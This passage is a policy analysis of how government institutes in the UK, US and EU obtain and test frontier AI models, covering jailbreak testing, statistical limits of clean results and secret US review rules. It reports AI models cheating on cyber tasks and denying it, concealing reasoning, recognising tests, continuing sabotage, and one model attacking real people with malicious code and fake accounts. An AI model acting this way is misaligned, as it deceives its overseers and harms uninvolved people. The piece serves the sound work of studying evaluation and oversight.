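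Anthropic also let the testers see its classifiers' scores as they worked. With the scores, a tester can tell whether rewording a request made it look less suspicious, even if the classifier still blocked it, and can improve the attack step by step. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the request was blocked.

OpenAI points out that AISI had tools and information that real attackers would lack, so a successful attack by AISI does not show that an outsider could have managed it. However, a failed attack by AISI, even with that help, would be much better evidence that the safeguard was strong than a failed attack by an outsider.

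Neither company's list includes the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy. A developer could let auditors run white-box methods through a controlled interface or at a secure site, and bind them by contract. AISI has also gained some access to the companies' own defences. In July 2026 it described attacks by its staff on the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their models. Evaluators can now also read a model's reasoning, which was barely possible when Casper and colleagues wrote. This may become less useful, because AISI reports that some models can leave specified content out of their reasoning when asked.

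Developers have a legitimate reason to attach conditions to deep access. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models acted against real people uninvolved in the evaluation. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and that it has since improved its containment and monitoring. A developer could reasonably ask for such improvements before supplying another unguarded model.

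### The dispute of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to approved American organisations. US testing bodies received it but AISI did not. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

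On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An administration official gave two reasons: Washington wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

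The American official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless US officials had already finished with it. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative or at the government's request. Anthropic's launch announcement said only that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access, and the company declined to comment to Politico.

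AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. It may also have lacked access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, and to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI launched the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects all three to the White House request, but neither company confirmed the connection.

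The White House changed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Narayan said the next day that he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. But he would not promise the arrangement would last, and told Bloomberg that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

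Anthropic did resume sharing models with AISI. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and included it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study of pre-release testing published on 2 December. AISI had thus regained deep access to Anthropic's most restricted line of models. The White House now allows the companies to share their models with AISI but, as before, nothing obliges them to.

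Either the company or its home government can therefore end voluntary access. None of the reasons given in September concerned the quality of AISI's work or its handling of secrets, so better testing would not have preserved its access. The US government can also do more than make requests, as its June export order against Anthropic showed.

### Cooperation or compulsion

Defenders of voluntary access can argue that it has produced more than a legal demand would. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI's testers, met them about once a week and dealt with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open at critical times. After government testers found a way to disguise harmful exchanges from its classifiers, the company redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the one flaw. A company that received a statutory demand might send only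 what the statute named, after its lawyers had checked it. Legislators would also struggle to write a law requiring engineers to be helpful.

This is plausible, though most of the evidence comes from the companies and the institute, which all have an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. It also holds only if law would replace cooperation. Parliament could guarantee a minimum, such as a set number of weeks' access to a version without safeguards, and leave developers free to offer more. A company that wanted its safeguards improved would still have reason to offer more. The European Union and some other jurisdictions already have laws that can compel access.

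The harder problem for Britain is that its laws have limited power over American companies. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A British statute also could not release an American company from a US export order. Statutory powers would therefore help AISI much more when a developer resists giving access than when the US government does. To protect its access against US government resistance, AISI would need a dependable commitment from the United States. The two countries' institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 that provided for joint testing and shared access to models, but it did not prevent the White House's request.

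## What government tests can and cannot show

After an institute obtains a model, it must turn a general worry, such as that the model could help criminals hack into companies, into something it can measure. How it chooses to measure the worry limits what the result can prove.

### How an institute tests a model

Testers start by describing a threat in enough detail to simulate it. For cyberattacks, AISI imagines an attacker who already has access to a company's network and directs a model to take over that network. For sabotage, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company and deliberately does poor work on safety projects.

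The testers then build tasks that stand in for the threat. AISI's narrow cyber tasks measure specific skills at four levels of difficulty. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it. This estimate gives officials an idea of how much skilled labour a model could save an attacker, although a model that completes the range might not be able to replace the expert on other work.

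Testers try to elicit a model's best performance because a serious attacker would do the same. They usually switch off its safeguards, let it make several attempts and give it a lot of computing power. In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a range. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so its score is a minimum estimate of its ability.

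Scores can also be too high. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may lack, so testers also have to check how it reached the answer.

The institute tests safeguards by attacking them while they are switched on. Its testers often look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, and record how long they take to find one. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly fortyfold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. If the first search had taken ten minutes, for example,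 the second would have taken just under seven hours, which might put off a casual user but not an organised group.

Finally, the institute has to say how uncertain its results are, especially because many of the published figures come from ten attempts or fewer.

### Published results

AISI's April evaluation of Mythos Preview used both kinds of cyber test. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

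Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A government could reasonably use this result to tell small companies to install security updates, but it would be much weaker grounds for predicting an attack on a bank.

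In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models averaged 20, according to CAISI (2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the range in one of ten attempts.

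Kimi K3's lower ranking does not necessarily mean it was less dangerous in practice. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) to measure their maximum ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards, so a criminal could have used almost all of the ability the testers measured.

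These tests also go out of date quickly. In April only Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. By late July four publicly released closed-weight models had done so, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Once several models can finish a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI said in April that it would need ranges with working defences.

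Safeguard testing has the clearest record of practical results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. The best-documented repair followed American tests in 2025, when CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of what an AI agent does, and produced an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

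OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, later cited the fix in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but it referred readers to the companies' own posts, so it added little independent confirmation. CAISI had received early access to the product but attacked the version OpenAI had already released, so customers were using a product with the flaws for a time.

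### What a clean result can prove

CAISI needed only one working attack to prove that ChatGPT Agent had a security problem. Testers need far more evidence to show that a model has no such problem, or that it almost never misbehaves.

After *n* independent runs without misbehaviour, the 95% upper bound on the true rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is why the black-box test of 3,000 prompts put the failure rate below about one in 1,000.

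After 300 test runs without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. That limit may be far too high. If customers gave the model a million similar jobs a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

To support a claim with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than once in 100,000 runs, the evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. That is 10,000 runs a day for 30 days, the entire testing window in the American scheme. A single failure in those 300,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the test would no longer support the claim.

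An institute could automate 300,000 short conversations, but the same number of long tasks could use up to 30 trillion tokens, at a limit of 100 million per run, which an attempt at The Last Ones can use. Direct testing is therefore unlikely to establish very low failure rates for the long, autonomous work that companies increasingly give to models.

Small samples also make models hard to compare. If the attempts were independent, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and Kimi K3's single success with a rate from under 1% to about 45%. These ranges overlap too much for the completed attacks alone to establish which model was better. The average number of steps gives more information because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

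The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given scenario. The evaluator then has only 30 independent observations, so the upper bound is about 10% rather than 1%.

Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench needs similar care, because it came from 41 different tasks, not 41 repeats of one. If the tasks were a random sample of all software flaws, the upper bound on Kimi K3's success rate would be about 7%. But they all come from one piece of software, so the bound would not apply to flaws in other software. In its AI 800-3 guidance, NIST argues that evaluations would be statistically sounder if evaluators explicitly adopted a statistical model for analysing their results. Readers could then see what the evaluators had assumed about the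 tasks and the repeats.

### When a model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. That assumption may be wrong if the model can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Souly and colleagues tried to measure the problem while testing Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for sabotage. They used another model to simulate the users and computer systems around the model being tested. To make the simulation convincing, they copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

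The researchers then asked models to distinguish records of real programming work by AISI staff from simulations of the same tasks. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, because the work itself was unusually sensitive. Better simulation may not solve this, since a test of high-stakes behaviour has to put something important at stake.

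Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning, where such mentions might have appeared.

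The testers also acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of getting away with it. In a later round, AISI again found no model that started sabotage unprompted. But when the testers placed models in situations where sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. A model that passes one version of a test may therefore fail a slightly different one.

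More recent models seem to suspect tests very often. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test from AISI's December study of how hard models are to monitor, the pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended. The 2025 models faced different scenarios, so the figures do not measure a trend precisely.

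A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never in ordinary use, and that it misbehaves in 5% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and in no others. It would then misbehave in 5% of ordinary runs but only 0.2% of test runs (5% of the remaining 4%). Testers would have about a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 runs (0.998 to the power of 300).

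More often than not, then, the evaluator would see no failures and report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, while customers experienced a rate of 5%. Extending the test to 1,500 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. But the average measured rate would still be 25 times too low, because extra runs reduce random error without changing how the model behaves when it detects a test.

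The example assumes that suspicion completely suppresses misbehaviour, but a model may notice the signs of a test and carry on exactly as before. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes noticing a test from behaving differently because of it, and complains that Anthropic's published account of Mythos 5.2 offers almost no estimate of the effect. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in its own automated behaviour tests and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. However, cheema points out that Anthropic did not say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Testers could investigate this by running matched scenarios that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

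A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even accompany worse behaviour. Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as was then standard in these tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

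The model's belief that nobody real would suffer is a poor reason for a developer to dismiss this behaviour, because the belief was wrong in July and a model could make the same mistake during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less confidence, at least until someone has measured how much the suspicion affects its behaviour.

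### Checking the company as well as the model

Evidence about a developer's conduct may exist only in company records, as Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows. Before disclosing three incidents in July 2026, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it included a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

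Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity. That finding depends on Anthropic's own search and its own model's reading of the results. An institute could not have discovered the January incident by testing the latest Claude model, even for a year, because the incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 on a partner's misconfigured system. Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing records for an outsider, which is some evidence that outside review can be useful even before the reviewer reads anything.

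Training records can also change how a test result should be interpreted. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists several disclosures the company made in August 2026, including that training had exposed models' written reasoning to considerable grading pressure. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to leave out thoughts that would lower its grade. An evaluator who counts how often the model mentions a test could then underestimate how often it notices one, and would need the training records to know this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

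According to thezvi, Anthropic also reported one instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted. Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe from inside the company relies partly on monitoring and restricted computing environments. To check that argument, a scrutineer has to find out whether the monitors were running, which activity they covered and how staff responded to alerts. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents.

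## Classified testing in the United States

AISI's reports give outsiders enough detail to dispute a sample size or a choice of scenario. The US government publishes far less about its tests of American models. Since June 2026 its main scheme has relied on a secret benchmark and an intelligence agency, and the White House has not published the rules for taking part.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

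President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. For instance, it created a clearinghouse, later known as GOLD EAGLE, through which agencies and companies can find and fix software flaws together. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme for frontier models.

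Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that determination to the NSA director, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST has a consulting role in the design of the scheme, but the order does not name it among those the director consults.

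The order leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold for covered models or also decides which models meet it. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director only sets it, and nobody is assigned to apply it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that analysed the order in June, concludes that the director has the final say on whether a model is covered. That reading is more practical, because section 3(b) invites developers to ask the government whether a particular model qualifies.

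The benchmark classifies models by how well they can hack. A model with a high score is "covered", but its score does not make it illegal to release.

Under the voluntary framework in section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask for a ruling on whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose these partners together. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers have anything similar. The order mentions critical infrastructure but sets no criteria for choosing the partners.

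The 30 days are a maximum, so under the order a developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 October could give the NSA access on either 1 September or 28 September. The period ends when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not require the developer to wait for the government's results.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under another clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company still waiting for a ruling could not use the order to demand one. The scheme is therefore designed to produce advisory evaluations. But section 3(c) limits only how officials may read section 3, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days later the government used export controls against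 Anthropic, which suspended two models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

### What the order leaves out

Section 3 covers only cyber risk. A model that was poor at hacking would stay below the threshold even if it could help somebody make a pathogen, deceived its users or sabotaged safety research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to AI security.

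The order also gives nobody access to a company's records or procedures. A developer could participate fully without showing the government its incident reports, its vendors' login records or the logs of its internal monitors. Because the access period is counted back from a release, a model that a company uses only internally might never reach the NSA. The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, which a pre-release review might not have covered.

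No developer has to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers may decline to join, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

Refusing may be harder than the text suggests. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme most large companies join will tend to become a standard the rest feel obliged to meet. Companies that hope to sell to the government also have a reason to cooperate, and US testing bodies did receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, when AISI did not. Foreign developers, however, might face objections from their own governments if they handed an unreleased model to an American signals-intelligence agency.

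### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The order gave the leading role to the NSA although the government already had a civilian testing body. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST at the end of 2023. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting or include every frontier company. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models and found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer.

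In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, supports the main point, saying that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress began asking why in August.

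CAISI still published its comparison of Kimi K3 with American models in late July, so the halt was not immediate or complete. The exception is awkward for the government because it shows officials can publish useful results about hacking ability when they want to. It also means the last prominent results from the American testers were about a foreign competitor.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre on an acting basis. The administration has renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

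Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials there could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, since an office that controls an agency's budget is well placed to influence its conclusions.

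The NSA has much greater resources, including secret knowledge of how foreign hackers operate. But it is also part of the government's market for these models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, three days after the order, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to test it carefully, but perhaps also a reason not to upset its supplier.

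### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the government had completed the voluntary testing framework by its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that the tests concerned cybersecurity and that the government was inviting developers to take part. The White House did not release the framework, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

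The next day, staff from the largest technology firms went to the White House to review the policy. Three people familiar with it told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Chinese developers publish many of the leading open models and would be unlikely to give the NSA a preview anyway. Even so, the policy exempts from early review the models that nobody can recall after release. The exemption would matter much more if open models caught up with the best closed ones, which they currently trail.

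On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis of the scheme. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The order gives officials no power to stop a release, but the claim that they choose which companies can release products could still be true in practice if the unpublished terms or informal pressure went further.

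A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

The lawsuit has so far produced very little. By mid-September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, and the AI critic Gary Marcus published a selection. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that officials had blacked out almost everything. The pages revealed little except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussion.

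Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused all of it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the index of these records that the law required the office to supply.

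| Records | Dates in 2026 | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, which discusses legal authority | 24 May | 7 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 |

The index shows more about the scheme than the 132 redacted pages did. The government must have treated at least one model as covered, and it was approving trusted partners five weeks before it finished the framework. The office says it took the partners' identities from confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which of them may have early access to the model, although the index does not describe the procedure. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

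### The September agreement and the Super Intelligence Force

While the framework stayed secret, the White House made a separate and more public agreement with the industry. On 29 September, after a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four points, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promise internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with enough authority for the oversight staff. They also promise outside assessments and an independent board committee to review reports on the controls.

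This agreement covers company conduct, which the executive order does not, and gives outside assessors a role. However, the companies would arrange the audits themselves, and the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. ABC News reports that the administration has also not explained how it will monitor compliance. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

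The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House has since said that Trump formally established the force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. It has not said whether the force will test models or what authority it will have over the NSA and CAISSI. The choice of Clayton suggests that the White House still sees frontier AI largely as a matter for the intelligence agencies.

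### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are good reasons to keep part of the testing secret. A published benchmark that uses real attack methods could teach them to criminals. One based on intelligence could also reveal which foreign hackers the NSA is watching and how much it knows about them. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. Companies may also be more willing to share an unreleased product with an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

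These reasons apply mostly to the benchmark and the detailed findings. They are much weaker for the framework, the seven pages of terms under which companies take part. The order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not say that about the framework. The National Cyber Director's office still cited national security as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. The document may contain details that deserve protection, but the office also refused to release an edited version, saying it could not separate out any part that was safe to publish.

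The main drawback is that outsiders cannot tell from a model's release whether it was tested or how the developer responded to the results. The model might have scored below the threshold, or scored above it and gone through a full review. The developer might also have ignored a warning or never contacted the NSA.

Customers lose information when the government doesn't publish its test results. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious weakness, and that a government review would find four out of five such weaknesses and never raise a false alarm. A published clean result would lower their estimate to about 5% (0.04 divided by 0.84). If the government publishes nothing and the developer can release the model whatever the result, the release gives customers no reason to change their estimate from 20%.

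The review could still protect customers. If the developer quietly fixed half of the weaknesses the reviewers found, the true chance would fall from 20% to 12%. But customers could rely on this improvement only if they knew that the review had happened and that the developer usually acted on such findings.

Secrecy also creates problems for developers. Ropes & Gray warns that they may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and that they had no chance to comment on the criteria, although they normally could when a federal agency sets a standard. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the arrangement favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If the framework exempts open-weight models, those developers have lost less than Stan implies.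 The disadvantage would fall mainly on a new company with a closed model, which would have to plan its release without knowing terms that its larger rivals had already discussed with officials.

Secret rules are also easier to apply unequally. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". No public evidence shows that officials have used the framework to favour anyone, but the government has withheld the 28 messages that would show whether they had cleared one company's customers quickly and kept another's waiting.

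The government could publish much more without giving away its methods. It could name the models it has examined, state whether each review is complete, and say in general terms whether it found problems and whether the developer fixed them. AISI's reports already go further. The government might need to delay publication while a developer fixes a flaw, but that would not justify withholding the information permanently.

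### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 policy paper, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, raises a different objection, that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If the benchmark missed an important kind of attack, for example, the same officials who had overlooked it would then certify that a model fell below the threshold.

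Under the text of the order, the NSA designs the benchmark jointly with the Treasury and CISA, so it has slightly less control than the paper suggests. But the other officials only advise on the final determination, and all of them work for the same president.

The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money and have no stake in whether a particular model is covered.

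Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists compares this to FedRAMP, the programme in which an outside assessor examines cloud-computing services before the government approves them for its own use. It accepts that another reviewer would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts and facilities.

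The proposal would probably make the testing more accurate. An assessor could run the benchmark again, look for kinds of attack that it missed and put any disagreement in writing. The proposal would do less to counter political pressure, because the centres depend on the agencies whose work they would be checking, and some centres have worked with those agencies for years. The public would learn nothing unless the government agreed to publish the assessors' conclusions. A second opinion would also use up part of an access period that lasts at most 30 days.

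The paper also recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This recommendation is easier to carry out than the other. A rule that gave early access to companies that run power grids or hospital networks would reveal almost nothing to an attacker about how the NSA tests a model, and a rejected company could at least see which requirement it had not met.

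## Legal powers to inspect in the European Union, China and US states

Unlike the American testing framework, the European Union's rules for frontier models are public and let officials inspect a model without the developer's consent. China reviews many AI services before the public may use them. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose information.

### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

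The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of work and be built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's current *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

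A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations, or six times the threshold. A company can therefore work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, but it can't do the same for the NSA's benchmark because that benchmark is secret.

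Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a model trained with little of it might still be very good at hacking. The Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore also place a model in the category because of its capabilities or impact, and it can revise the threshold as technology changes.

The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market its provider. A provider that knows it is developing a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission. It must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

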